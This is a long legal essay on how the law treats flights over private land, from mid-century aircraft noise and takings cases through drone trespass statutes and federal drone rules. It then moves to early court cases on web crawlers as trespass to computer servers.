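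Sound spreads sideways, so a house next to a runway may get more noise than one under the flight path. The 10th Circuit's *Batten v. United States* (1962) concerned ten homes in Pauline, Kansas, beside an Air Force base that had expanded to accommodate about a hundred six-engine jets. Crews warmed up the engines on a ramp that came within 650 feet of one owner's land. Noise on the owners' properties measured 90 to 117 decibels, and the Air Force required its own staff to wear ear plugs at 95 decibels and above. Oily soot settled on the laundry. The homes had lost between 41% and 55% of their value.

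The owners recovered nothing. Planes had flown over their houses only a few times, and the majority held that there is no taking without a physical invasion. It treated the noise and smoke as "consequential" damage of the sort that everyone near the base suffered to some degree. Chief Judge Murrah, dissenting, asked whether interference became a taking when the window glass rattled or when it fell out. His test would have been whether the harm was direct, severe and particular enough that the public ought to bear it.

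The Oregon Supreme Court sided with Murrah in *Thornburg v. Port of Portland* (1962). The Thornburgs lived under the approach to one runway, but most of the noisy jets used another, whose flight path passed about 1,000 feet to one side of their land. The trial judge told the jury to consider only flights directly over their land and below 500 feet, and the jury found no taking.

The state's highest court held that the jury should have heard about the jets outside the box. Noise can be a nuisance, and under older law a neighbor who kept up a nuisance for long enough could acquire an easement to continue it. A government that acquires an easement over private land must pay for it. If noise from straight overhead can create an easement, so can the same noise from another direction. The court also called the reasoning in *Batten* circular. The majority there had found no taking because the damage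 was consequential, and had called the damage consequential because there was no taking.

The disagreement goes back to Douglas's opinion, which, as the Oregon judges noticed, used the language of trespass and nuisance almost interchangeably. Readers can reach *Batten* by stressing the "invasions" of the Causbys' air, or *Thornburg* by stressing the ruined chicken farm. Oregon's reasoning is better, since noise and light frightened the Causbys' hens and would have done so even if the bombers had passed just outside the fence. *Batten* does set a clear limit on what an airport can owe, but that is an argument about cost, and the Oregon judges said that it should be defended as one.

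Whether landowners can be compensated for harm from aircraft that don't fly directly over their land still depends on the state. Many state constitutions require payment for property that the government has "damaged" as well as property it has taken. MTAS's *Aircraft Overflights*, a guide for Tennessee cities reviewed in August 2025, advises that noise, vibration and pollution may amount to a taking in Tennessee even without a direct overflight.

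### A photograph of Coppings Farm

In 1974 Skyviews, a company that photographed houses from the air and offered the pictures to the homeowners, tried to sell Lord Bernstein a photograph of his country home in Kent. He demanded that the company hand over or destroy the prints and negative. An 18-year-old secretary replied by offering to sell him the negative for £15, and he sued for trespass and invasion of privacy.

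In the England and Wales High Court case *Bernstein v Skyviews & General Ltd* (1977), Skyviews claimed that its plane had flown at about 630 feet, 30 metres outside the boundary of Lord Bernstein's land. Lord Bernstein sent a photographer up in a helicopter to recreate Skyviews' picture, and argued that the plane had been at around 1,000 feet and just inside the boundary. Mr Justice Griffiths found that it had probably crossed the land at some point without consent.

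The judge still found no trespass. Taken literally, the ad coelum maxim would mean that a satellite trespasses whenever it passes over a suburban garden. He limited the owner's rights to the height necessary for the ordinary use and enjoyment of the land and its buildings. Above that height, an owner has no greater rights than any other member of the public. The plane had not interfered with any use of Coppings Farm, and taking a photograph is not unlawful. Winning on trespass would have done Lord Bernstein little good, because Skyviews could have taken nearly the same picture from outside his land.

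Griffiths added that constant aerial surveillance, with photographs of a person's every activity, might well be a nuisance. He also thought the statutory protection for flights at a reasonable height would have covered Skyviews.

Phippard's *Trespass by aircraft* identifies a puzzle in that second defense. Parliament protected harmless flights at a reasonable height, which implies that a harmless flight through the owner's air would otherwise be a trespass. But if a flight is a trespass only when it interferes with the use of the land, harmless flights would not need the protection. The High Court applied the *Bernstein* test again in a 2025 drone case without resolving this.

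The English and American tests both start from the use of the land. *Bernstein* uses it to set how high the owner's rights extend, while the Restatement makes interference with it a separate condition. A quiet plane that passes once just above Ann's chimney would be trespassing under the English test unless the statutory defense applied. An American court could dismiss her claim because the flight had not interfered with her use of the land.

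### Three aircraft over one farm

Suppose Ann now lives on her field and keeps dairy cows there, and an airliner flies over at 30,000 feet. She has no claim in the United States or England. The airliner is far above the US federal minimums, which are still generally 500 feet in open country and 1,000 feet above nearby obstacles over towns.

A military bomber crosses Ann's farm every day at 83 feet on its way to land. In the United States, that height is very likely within the immediate reaches of her land, and after *Griggs* the 1958 change to navigable airspace does not help the government. Ann must still prove substantial interference. If her cows give less milk and the farm loses value, she has a strong claim, though one flight a day is fewer than the Causbys seem to have endured, and Douglas set no minimum. If she won, she would get money, but the flights would continue. If her field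 were vacant, *Pueblo of Sandia* suggests she would get nothing.

Suppose a helicopter passes once over Ann's land at 150 feet. Federal rules let helicopters fly below the usual minimums if they do so without hazard to people or property on the ground. According to the *Michigan Law Review* note, the outcome for flights between 50 and 500 feet depends on the facts. A single pass that disturbs nobody is neither a substantial interference nor a frequent flight, so it is neither a trespass nor a taking. If the cows panic and break a fence, Ann may be able to sue the pilot for negligence. In England, the helicopter's owner would be liable for the fence without proof of negligence.

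A telephone wire at the same 150 feet might bother Ann even less than the helicopter did, but under *Butler* she could have it removed because it stays in place.

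## Explanations of why the boundary moved

A landowner can make a telephone company remove a harmless wire strung over her land, but she cannot stop a harmless plane from flying over it. Scholars disagree about why the law treats the two differently, and their explanations suggest different lessons for later technologies. If planes gained the right to use the upper air because pilots could not ask every landowner for permission, then newcomers who can easily ask should still have to. If landowners never owned air they could not use, the difficulty of asking them all is irrelevant. If airlines and the armed forces simply got the law they wanted, we can learn little from the history about what is fair.

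### Ten thousand consents

Suppose an airline wants to fly from New York to Los Angeles over 2,500 miles of land with four owners to the mile, or 10,000 owners. The route would earn a profit of $200,000 a year. High flights would bother each owner by ten cents' worth a year, or $1,000 in all, so the flights are worth having. But if it costs $50 to trace each owner, check the title and get a signature, the airline has to spend $500,000 before the first take-off, and it gives up the route.

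Even if the airline could reach every owner for nothing, it would need all of them to agree. If each owner were 99.9% likely to accept a fair offer, the chance that all 10,000 would accept would be about 1 in 22,000. Any owner could also wait until the others had signed and then demand most of the $199,000 gain.

Pilots at cruising height can fly around a few stubborn owners, so holdouts matter less there than this arithmetic suggests. But they would still have to find the owners of the land under the detour. Near a runway, an airport has few owners to find but cannot route its planes around them. Planes on the Causbys' landing path dropped one foot for every thirty they flew, so they covered their last 500 feet of height in less than three miles. At four owners to the mile, they crossed the land of about eleven people. If one of them holds out, a public airport can use compulsory purchase.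 The bargaining argument therefore favors free passage high up and payment low down, which is roughly what American law provides.

Heller (2010), in *Gridlock Economy*, calls the general problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people can block one another that a resource goes to waste. In the Middle Ages, German barons built so many tollbooths along the Rhine that boatmen stopped making the journey. In the 1950s, Quaker Oats divided about twenty acres of the Klondike into 21 million one-square-inch parcels and put the deeds in cereal boxes. If anyone had found oil there, Heller writes, finding and bargaining with the owners would have cost too much even if they had all negotiated in good faith.

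Claeys's *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Gridlock* quotes Heller's discussion of airspace, which applies the same reasoning to the ad coelum maxim. If planes needed permission from the owner of every column of air they crossed, "[a]ir travel would be a missing market". In Heller's account, the law adjusted property rights to make room for a valuable technology, and landowners were owed nothing because nothing had been taken from them. This account leaves out the Causbys, whom the government had to pay.

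Some of Heller's other examples suggest that property rights are only part of the problem. Homeowners near Chicago's O'Hare Airport held up new runways for decades, and communities around New York sued over redesigned flight paths. They used local politics and the courts, and did not own the land or air in question. Epstein, in *Heller's Gridlock Economy in Perspective*, agrees that gridlock is a serious problem but denies that private ownership is its main source.

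### What landowners did about planes overhead

Landowners hardly ever brought the lawsuits that would have grounded air travel, as the legal historian Stuart Banner recounts in his 2008 book *Who Owns the Sky?* According to Huebert's 2010 review of the same title, apparently nobody ever sued a balloonist just for flying over their land. Banner concludes that neither landowners nor balloonists "thought there was anything wrong with overflights".

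Lawyers worried that if they were not careful, "they might put an end to aviation before it began", as Banner puts it. Part of their difficulty came from their beliefs about what judges could do. Lawyers who believed that judges make the law could just ask for a better rule, but those who believed that judges discover it had to argue that earlier courts had misread Roman law, or that the maxim had always meant less than its words. This is a reason for caution about the Ninth Circuit's statement in *Hinman* that the maxim "never was the law". The statement may be good history, but it was also convenient for a court that did not want to admit to changing the law.

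By the time the Supreme Court decided *Causby* in 1946, practice had largely settled the question of high flight. Claeys lists eight disputes that Banner treats at length, and at least six of them arose from airfields. Another, *Commonwealth v. Nevin* (1922), was a Pennsylvania trespass prosecution in which the court acquitted the flyer, mainly because a person flying over the land could not have known that the owner objected. The "countless trespass suits" that Justice Douglas warned of had not materialized in the twenty years since Congress opened the upper air.

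The statutes may have discouraged such suits, but landowners had little to gain from them anyway. They could recover only nominal damages for a harmless trespass, and in *Smith v. New England Aircraft* the Massachusetts court refused to ban flights even at 100 feet over woodland. Without the threat of a ban, the 10,000 owners in the example would have had much less power to hold out against the airline than a strict property rule implies.

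Banner nonetheless ends by explaining the change through bargaining costs. If bargaining were free, he argues, pilots would have paid landowners a small price and flown just as much. Because bargaining is expensive, people who want to use a new technology try to change the law instead. Huebert objects that no judge can know what price the owners would have asked, and that the price would not justify taking away their right. Landowners' long tolerance of balloons is some evidence that the price would have been low. But balloons were rare, and people who did not mind one a year might have charged more for a plane every hour.

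### Claeys's case that courts abolished nothing

Claeys disputes the starting point of the familiar story. He argues that property in land had always been meant to let owners use it, and that the maxim was a rough summary of what usually served that purpose. Judges set the maxim aside where it did not. For example, they did not treat oil and gas as part of the land above, because both move and can escape from one owner's land. Many states also excused harmless trespasses by wandering cattle, and older law did the same for hunters. So judges already had a way to deal with a useful activity that constantly caused harmless entries.

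Claeys applies this reasoning to the air. Near the ground, an owner needs the air for her buildings and for light, and people naturally see a house and the space around it as one thing. High up, nobody can fence or occupy the air, and controlling it does almost nothing for the land below. Before aviation, though, nobody else had much use for the high air either, so ownership with no upper limit did the public no harm and made it easy for buyers, lenders and neighbors to know who owned what. Once airplanes made the high air valuable to the public, judges who cared about use had a reason to open it.

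On this view, landowners gave up control of air that they could not use, but they also gained as travelers and as buyers of goods sent by air. Judges called such an exchange an "average reciprocity of advantage". The exchange fails near a runway, where cheaper air freight does not make up for a ruined chicken farm, so the owner there should get money. Property scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith object that at the time of the first suits, nobody could be sure that air travel would benefit everyone. Claeys replies that officials always have to act on incomplete information.

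Claeys is persuasive about the law's purpose but less so about the rule. He accepts that applying the maxim upward without limit made sense before 1920, and that regulators later had to override state trespass law to protect airlines. The Massachusetts court relied on statutes of that kind when it allowed flights above 500 feet. If that is right, the rule changed while its purpose stayed the same, and landowners did lose a legal claim.

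The idea of use is also flexible. Ann can order a harmless walker off a field she never uses. Claeys sensibly explains that owners plan better when they have full control of the surface. But the Hinmans lacked that control over air they might later build in. To explain why full control stops somewhere above the roof, Claeys has to consider the burden it would put on everyone else, much of which comes from bargaining.

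### Airlines and the armed forces

The armed forces had more influence over sovereignty than over ownership. Treaties of 1899 and 1907 banned dropping weapons from balloons, and in the same period most international lawyers held that no state had sovereignty over the air. According to *International Law and Totalitarian War*, that view changed very quickly once states used aircraft in the First World War. But sovereignty did not settle who owned the air over Ann's field. The American government claimed a landowner's air in *Causby* and lost. The Air Force won in *Batten*, where homeowners beside its base received no compensation for the noise.

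The aviation industry got much of what it wanted from legislatures. Huebert writes that it asked for federal regulation because states had different rules for licensing pilots and registering aircraft, and because the public was afraid to fly. The uniform state law avoided the question of paying landowners for their air by declaring the right of flight as if it had always existed. Landowners, each with a little to lose, could not stop these laws. Huebert adds that federal control spared the industry expenses such as working out a system of rights to air routes and persuading customers that flying was safe.

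The uniform law also made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground even when nobody had been careless, though, which an industry writing its own law would hardly have chosen. Judges were not especially deferential to the industry either. In *Gay v. Taylor* (1932), a Pennsylvania judge wrote that the people in this "glamorous" new business were "no more privileged to infringe on the rights of others" than anyone else. The industry's influence is clearer in the rules on who pays for low flights. After *Griggs*, the public airport, rather than the airlines directly, compensates landowners. In Britain, where no constitutional rule required Parliament to pay landowners, people under a flight path lost their claims for ordinary noise altogether.

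### Cases that separate the explanations

We can compare the importance of bargaining costs and the owner's use by looking at cases in which an owner is easy to find but is not using the space. Flights at 10,000 feet don't help, because a plane at that height crosses thousands of properties and disturbs none of them, so both explanations fit.

In *Hinman*, the airlines needed the consent of only a few owners near the Burbank airfield. If bargaining costs had been the reason for the rule, the Hinmans should have kept their right, but they lost because they were not using the air. The Pueblo of Sandia lost for a similar reason, even though it was a single neighbor at the end of a runway. Both results favor Claeys's emphasis on use, though *Hinman* takes it further than he might accept.

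*Bocardo*, a case about underground drilling, points the other way. The oil company could easily have identified the owner of the Oxted Estate, who had no use for rock 800 feet down, and the owner still won a trespass claim. 99% Invisible, a design podcast, reports that an American court reached the opposite result in 1931, ruling that a sewer 150 feet down was not on the homeowner's land. That ruling limited ownership in a case that didn't involve airplanes, as Claeys would expect. But a sewer runs under many houses, so the bargaining-cost explanation would predict the same result.

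*Butler* is harder to explain with the bargaining account. A long telephone line crosses as many properties as a flight does, yet the New York judges did not excuse the company from getting consent. The difference is that the wire stayed in place, so Butler could not have built through it, whereas a plane occupies the air only while passing through.

Landowners' current and likely near-term use of the space best explains where judges drew the line. Bargaining costs explain why judges could not leave landowners even a nominal claim above it, since that claim would have been useless to the landowners and a nuisance to everyone else. Political influence explains why legislatures acted before most courts did, as well as some of the differences over who pays.

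### What landowners lost

In the high air, landowners lost mainly the chance to charge a toll. If the airline in the example had split its whole $199,000 gain equally, each owner would have received about $20 a year. But finding each owner would have cost the airline more than that, so it could never have paid them. The legal right they lost was therefore worth almost nothing in practice, and they kept the freedom to build upward.

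Losses were larger near airports, and the law did not always compensate landowners for them. The Causbys and Griggs were paid, but the homeowners in *Batten* and the Pueblo of Sandia got nothing.

Rule argues in *Airspace in a Green Economy* that interest in renewable energy has made the air above land more valuable than ever. How people describe the old right also matters in current disputes. Turner and Baxenberg, in *Clearing the Air*, call the ad coelum doctrine "defunct" and accuse advocates of landowners' rights against drones of trying to revive it. On Claeys's account, those landowners would be defending low airspace they never lost.

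Claeys also warns against treating the airplane as a typical case. Landowners lost almost nothing when the high air was opened to aircraft, so nobody had to weigh a serious loss against the gain. In 2005 the law professor Lawrence Lessig used the airplane story to defend Google, which was copying millions of library books to make them searchable without first asking the copyright holders. Claeys thinks there were good arguments on both sides of that dispute. He points out that authors make their living by controlling copies, so they had more at stake than a farmer does in the air at 10,000 feet.

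## Drones and the air near the ground

Drones, unlike airliners, fly in the low air that landowners kept. Since 2016, federal rules have required small commercial drones to stay within 400 feet of the ground or a structure, below the 500-foot minimum for planes in open country. Landowners have their strongest claim to this layer, although *Causby* did not settle how high that claim reaches.

Drones also do a different kind of harm from the Causbys' bombers. A small electric drone can hover 60 feet above a garden, too quietly to be heard indoors, and film the people outside. The flight is plainly low, but the drone's owner can argue that it has not interfered with anyone's use of the land. Drones are cheap and need no airfield. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a legal review by Congress's audit agency, Americans outside government had about 1.7 million small drones in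 2019 and used roughly three-quarters of them for recreation.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Restatement's test for planes, which requires substantial interference as well as low flight, applies to drones. The industry says it does, because Congress has defined drones as aircraft. Its opponents would apply the older rule for objects, under which sending something over another person's land is a trespass even if it does no harm. The Restatement's examples of such objects include advertising kites and balloons, and a two-pound drone is more like a kite than like the bombers in *Causby*. GAO also points out that Douglas asked in that case only for "direct and immediate" interference. The requirement that interference be substantial comes from the Restatement, and it could decide a case about a quiet drone.

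### A shotgun in Kentucky and an ordinance in Massachusetts

In 2015 William Merideth shot down John Boggs's drone in Kentucky. Boggs put the damage at $1,500 and sued in federal court for trespass to chattels, which is wrongful interference with someone else's movable property. He also asked the court to declare that the drone had been in federal airspace rather than on Merideth's property, that it had not invaded Merideth's privacy, and that landowners may not shoot at drones flown in that way.

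In *Boggs v. Merideth* (2017), Judge Russell dismissed the suit without deciding any of this. A federal court could hear the dispute only if Boggs's own claim depended on federal law, but it rested on Kentucky law. Airspace would come up only if Merideth argued that he was protecting his land and Boggs replied that the drone was not on it. Russell also thought the airspace question mattered little to the federal system as a whole, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, was not a party and nobody knew of another pending case like it.

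Even if a court had ruled that the drone was over Merideth's land, he might still have been liable. Under the Restatement, a person may damage someone else's belongings to protect land only if he reasonably believes the damage is necessary and the harm he does is reasonable compared with the harm threatened. A Kentucky court would have had to decide whether firing a shotgun at the drone met that test. Destroying an aircraft can also be a federal crime, but Justice Department officials told GAO that as of August 2020 they had charged nobody for shooting down a drone.

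In December 2016, Newton, a city outside Boston, passed an ordinance that barred drones below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission, and at any height over city land without the city's. Drone owners also had to register their drones with the city clerk and keep them in sight. The penalty was a $50 fine after one warning. Michael Singer, a Newton resident with a federal drone pilot's certificate, challenged these rules.

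In *Singer v. City of Newton*, Judge Young (2017) struck down all the provisions Singer had challenged, because federal law overrides conflicting local law. The FAA required drones to stay below 400 feet, and Newton banned them below 400 feet without the landowner's permission, so a pilot needed permission to fly anywhere in the city. But Young rejected Singer's broader argument that Congress had left cities no role. The FAA had listed trespass, privacy and zoning among the subjects it generally does not regulate. Newton's ban on drone surveillance, which Singer had not challenged, stayed in force, and the city was free to redraft the rest.

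So a city cannot ban drones from all of its airspace. Young did not decide whether it could restrict them in the lowest 50 feet, or whether a landowner could sue over a drone outside her bedroom window. Newton also did not specifically answer the argument that its rules conflicted with federal ones, so a better-argued case might come out differently.

### State statutes

Some legislatures have let landowners sue over low drone flights without banning the flights. Oregon's 2013 statute covered flights below 400 feet, and Nevada's 2015 statute covers flights below 250. Under both, the owner can sue only if the operator has flown below that height over the property before and the owner has told him not to. An owner who wins can recover three times the damage and get a court order against further flights. Nevada exempts registered businesses that fly with federal approval, as long as they do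 not unreasonably interfere with the existing use of the land.

Under a notice rule, a drone operator does not have to ask every landowner in advance, and an owner who objects can still keep the drone out. But the owner has to raise the objection, which is difficult if he cannot tell whose drone it is.

California and Florida passed laws in 2015 that restrict surveillance instead, and neither law sets a height. In California, a person who enters the air above someone's land without permission to record private activity there can be liable for invasion of privacy if a reasonable person would find the intrusion offensive. Florida bars drone surveillance that violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Its law presumes that people have this expectation on their own property if nobody standing lawfully at ground level could see them, even if a pilot could.

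### The model law

The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the 1922 aeronautics law, began work on a model drone law in late 2017, hoping to spare operators a different rule in every state. Its drafting committee published nine drafts between March 2018 and June 2019.

The first four drafts treated any flight below a fixed height as a trespass, even without proof of harm, unless the landowner had agreed to it. The height was 100 feet in some drafts and 200 in others, measured from the ground or from whatever stood on it. The committee argued that *Causby* had never established where the public highway in the sky begins. It thought the test for planes suited a time when aircraft rarely came near people, and no longer made sense with millions of drones flying close to the ground. It also expected a right to exclude drones to protect some privacy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations'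 *The Drone Revolution Shakes Up Tort Law*, the draft also let people sue over drone recordings of private acts or trade secrets if the recording was highly offensive.

Drone companies objected that only the FAA may create no-fly zones, and that *Causby* rested on harm to the use of the land. They also doubted that anyone on the ground could tell a drone at 100 feet from one at 200. In July 2018 the top lawyers of the FAA and the Department of Transportation wrote that a 200-foot exclusion zone would be "in tension with decades of established precedent". Those precedents concerned planes, so the lawyers were assuming that the law should treat a drone as a plane, which was the main point in dispute. The FAA took no official position on the drafts or on whether federal law would override a state's line.

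The committee's chair suggested letting each state choose a height, or merely presuming that low flights were trespasses, but neither idea satisfied the critics. In early 2019 the committee dropped the line and required substantial interference with the use of the land. The June 2019 draft listed twelve factors for judges to weigh, including the flight's purpose, height, duration and frequency, and whether anyone on the land saw or heard the drone. Judges could also consider anything else that seemed relevant.

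The industry supported this version, and property lawyers attacked it. The American Bar Association's real property section called it an "unworkable balancing test". Henry Smith, the Harvard professor in charge of the new Restatement of Property, wrote that it "extends the navigable airspace down to the grass tops". A member of the drafting committee warned that landowners would have to sue over flights that did not bother them, because a court might treat their silence as consent.

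The commission withdrew the draft before its members could vote on it at their July 2019 meeting in Anchorage. Members approved a model law on driverless cars at that meeting, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Annual Report 2018/2019* (2019). In January 2020 the commission suspended the drone project.

Smith's own project, the new Restatement, then produced a compromise draft. It treats entry into air that the landowner "actually possessed" as a trespass without proof of harm. In air that she only has the right to possess, she must show substantial interference. A drone that flew under Ann's porch roof would presumably trespass even if it did no harm, while one high above her empty pasture would trespass only if it caused substantial interference. The draft is closer to *Causby* than either version of the model law, but judges would still have to decide where possession ends.

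### Open air, licenses or leases

Turner and Baxenberg make the industry's case for keeping low airspace open to drones. They argue that navigable airspace has no single floor, because the minimum safe height depends on the aircraft and the place. The FAA set no minimum for small drones because no height below 400 feet is inherently unsafe for them. On this view, navigable airspace for a drone starts at the ground. They add that if every landowner could exclude drones, the country would have millions of "de facto air traffic controllers".

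Their point about navigable airspace doesn't fully support their conclusion, because the planes in *Griggs* were in navigable airspace too, and the county still had to pay. Federal power over the lowest air is also less certain than they suggest. In 2016 a federal judge in Connecticut let the FAA investigate people who had mounted a handgun and a flamethrower on drones, but thought there were "substantial questions" about its power to penalize them for flying over their own property. The safety argument is better, since drones that had to avoid scattered forbidden lots would make more turns and fly farther. But route-planning software could account for landowners' refusals.

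Troy Rule, who wrote *Airspace in a Green Economy*, would give landowners a definite right to exclude drones from the air below the minimum altitudes for planes. Delivery companies could then buy licenses to fly through it. GAO quotes his warning that if the FAA overrode all state drone limits and trespass claims, this might be "one of the largest uncompensated transfers of property interests in United States history".

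Licensing would cost drone companies less than it would have cost the airlines, but it would not be cheap. A drone flying two miles across a suburb of 100-foot lots passes over about 106 of them. At $50 an owner, the consents would cost $5,300, which no single delivery could repay. If the company flew the same route 20 times a day for a year, the cost would fall to 73 cents a delivery. An online registry where owners could post a price or refuse permission could reduce the cost further, and drones could fly around the lots of owners who refused. Licensing works less well for one-off trips, such as a flight to inspect a single roof.

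Drones could avoid most of these owners' land by flying along leased routes above public roads. A paper described in Unmanned Airspace's *Uncertainty around federal and state regulatory responsibilities threatens US drone industry progress* proposes that states and cities lease such routes and that courts presume private rights end at a certain height. A drone would cross private land only near the customer, who has agreed to the visit. On a square street grid, a path along the roads is at most 41% longer than a straight line.

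Houses along a leased road would get the noise even if no drone flew directly over them. Their owners would have no takings claim under *Batten* but might have one under Oregon's *Thornburg*. Leasing would also let the city decide who may fly there, and Turner and Baxenberg argue that safety depends on having one regulator instead of 40,000 municipal governments.

### Whether forced overflight is a taking

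In an article for the Federalist Society, Brent Skorup argues that too many officials and drone operators treat landowners' air rights as government property. He describes an Arizona woman who was alarmed to learn that her home was under a planned "drone highway".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) gives landowners a new argument. A California regulation let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held 6–3 that this was a taking because the state had taken away the growers' right to exclude. The growers did not have to prove a particular amount of harm, and it did not matter that the organizers came and went. Chief Justice Roberts cited *Causby* as an earlier example of this principle.

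If a state required landowners to allow harmless drones at 60 feet, and Ann previously had a right to keep them out, the state would have taken that right. By the reasoning in *Cedar Point*, it would owe her money even if no drone ever disturbed her cows. The same would be true of the FAA if it overrode her state's trespass law.

The argument depends on what Ann already owned. The growers had a right to keep people off their fields, but if the Restatement is correct that a harmless low flight is not a trespass, Ann never had a right to stop one. Roberts also wrote that the government takes nothing when it enforces a longstanding limit on ownership. In *Causby*, flights were a taking only if they were low and frequent enough to interfere with the use of the land. *Cedar Point* is therefore a strong argument against a state that has treated low flight as trespass and then abolishes the claim,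 but a much weaker one in a state whose courts adopted the Restatement's test decades ago.

The current federal drone rules probably do not take landowners' property. One lawyer told GAO that the FAA has decided only that drones can fly safely below 400 feet, and has not given them a right to cross anyone's land. The lawyer thought there would be a serious takings argument if the rules gave drones that right at the lowest heights. If a court agreed, compensation for occasional quiet flights might be a few dollars per owner, but a government would owe it to millions of households.

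### Federal rules in late 2026

Landowners can do little with a right to sue if they cannot tell whose drone it is. The FAA's remote identification rule, adopted in 2021 and fully enforced since March 2024, requires most drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position, height and speed, and the location of the operator or the take-off point. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a phone app, but the app does not show the operator's name, which the FAA shares only with the police and other authorities. Website owners have a similar difficulty telling who runs a crawler, because the people who send crawlers choose how to label them.

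Remote identification makes notice statutes like Nevada's more useful, because it may let Ann find the pilot and object in person. It also weakens the industry's complaint that nobody can judge a drone's height by eye. An operator can switch the broadcast off, but Justice Department officials told GAO that a drone that wasn't broadcasting would stand out from the ones that comply.

Delivery companies need to fly drones farther than a pilot can see. Under the 2016 rules, most commercial operators must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver, and some delivery companies have flown under airline rules instead. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the limit as a serious handicap after disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. On August 7, 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would make longer flights routine.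 According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from sites with controlled access.

The rule is not yet final. The FAA missed a deadline of February 1, 2026, set by executive order, and DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a plane or helicopter that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone. It would keep priority when using an airport or heliport, in the airspace around busy airports, and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots have always had priority over drones, but would keep it everywhere only if they carried equipment that broadcasts their position. Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that the White House had been reviewing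 the final text since July 10 and had not cleared it by December 3, four days before the deadline set by Congress. The dispute concerns priority among aircraft, so its outcome will not settle what landowners can object to.

### A delivery at 250 feet and a camera at 60

Suppose a drone carrying a neighbor's groceries crosses Ann's dairy farm once at 250 feet. She has no claim under the Restatement, because one quiet pass does not interfere with her use of the land. Whether the drone entered the land's immediate reaches is uncertain, since the Restatement's commentary ordinarily places flights above 500 feet outside them and treats 150 feet as a question for the jury. Nevada's statute covers only flights below 250 feet, so it does not cover this one. Under Oregon's 2013 statute, Ann could have objected and then sued over the next delivery. The model law's 200-foot line would have allowed the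 flight over her pasture but not over a 90-foot silo, where the line would have risen to 290 feet.

Suppose three companies each send fifty drones a day along that route, and the cows give less milk. Ann has a much better case, at least in nuisance, where she need not show that the drones were in the immediate reaches of her land. But each company can answer that its own fifty flights did little harm, and a court would have to decide whether to consider the three companies' flights together.

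If a drone instead hovers 60 feet above Ann's yard for twenty minutes and films through her kitchen window, the rules lead to very different results. Under the early drafts of the model law, the drone would be trespassing as soon as it arrived. Under Nevada's statute, she has no claim until it comes back after she has objected. Under the Restatement, the height is very likely low enough, but she has to persuade a judge that the filming interferes substantially with her use of the land. If she was out that day and learned of the video later, she would probably fail. The twelve-factor draft would have helped her somewhat, because a judge could have considered why the drone was there and how long it stayed. The California and Florida laws suit her complaint best, since they concern the recording itself.

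The pilot could also move sideways and film from above the public road. Ann would then have no trespass claim at any height, just as Lord Bernstein could not have stopped Skyviews from taking photographs of his house from outside his boundary. A privacy law like Florida's could still protect her. If her city leased the air above its roads, many more drones would pass that window.

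## What counts as entering a computer without permission

A program copies a website by sending messages to its server, which sends back pages. Nobody enters the building where the server stands, but in the 1990s companies that objected to such messages sued for trespass. American judges had to decide whether the owner must show harm, as a landowner must when a plane flies over the land but not when someone walks onto it. They also had to decide whether a server that responds to everybody can still be closed to one visitor.

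### How much harm an owner must show

Trespass to chattels, the claim that John Boggs brought over his drone, also covers servers, because a server is movable property. Unlike trespass to land, it requires harm. A man who leans on Ann's truck owes her nothing unless he damages it or keeps her from using it for a substantial time. In a 1949 New Hampshire case, a dog named Toby bit a child, and his owners argued that she had committed trespass to chattels by pulling his ears. The court disagreed because nobody claimed that she had hurt him.

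The Restatement attributes the difference to self-help. An owner may use reasonable force to protect her belongings even from harmless meddling, and the law treats that as enough protection. For a server, self-help means requiring a password or blocking certain IP addresses.

In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), the court extended trespass to chattels to calls made by a computer program. Two California teenagers who wanted free long-distance calls tried to guess a phone company's access codes, first by hand and then with the program, which made about 1,300 calls in seven hours. It never found a working code, but it tied up the lines so that paying customers could not get through. Internet providers then won similar cases against advertisers whose bulk email clogged the providers' machines.

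Crawlers came next. Bidder's Edge let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once, and 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. The two companies tried to agree on a license, but eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a shopper asked for something, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings repeatedly so that it could answer faster. Bidder's Edge stopped when eBay told it to, but started again a few weeks later because rival sites were showing eBay's listings. eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, and Bidder's Edge evaded the blocks by sending its requests through other computers.

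In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, eBay objected to a Bidder's Edge crawler that made about 100,000 requests a day. eBay estimated that these requests made up between 1.11% and 1.53% of the load on its listing servers, and compared them to an army of 100,000 robots entering a shop every day to check the prices. Judge Whyte replied that the robots would make up fewer than two in every hundred customers, and that the other customers would never see them. He also criticized eBay's estimate that it had lost $45,323 to $61,804 over ten months. The estimate attributed a share of the cost of eBay's whole system to Bidder's Edge, and eBay could not name any expense that the crawler had added.

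eBay won anyway. Whyte reasoned that if he let Bidder's Edge carry on, other companies would copy it, and together they might slow the site or crash it. He ordered Bidder's Edge not to copy the auction database with any automated program until the trial, unless eBay agreed in writing. He added that eBay's servers were private property to which it gave the public only conditional access, so it did not matter that anyone could visit the site.

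This reasoning has the flaw that Judge Hickenlooper saw in *Swetland*, the Ohio airport case. It can make a crawler that does no harm a trespasser because of other crawlers that have not arrived. But Whyte had good reason to expect them, since Bidder's Edge had started again only because its rivals were crawling. Licensing also proved practical. WilmerHale's *Web Site Spidering May Constitute* (2000) reports that eBay's legal actions persuaded most of the major auction-search sites to take a license. There were few of them and eBay could find them all, so bargaining was much easier than it would have been for an airline with 10,000 landowners below.

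Other courts disagreed about what an owner has to prove, and the Ninth Circuit listed rulings on both sides in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). A federal appeals court in New York ruled for Register.com, which registers web addresses, because a competitor's crawler could harm its servers, though it had not yet done so. A federal judge in Los Angeles ruled against Ticketmaster in 2003 because crawling a public site for information was not harm in itself.

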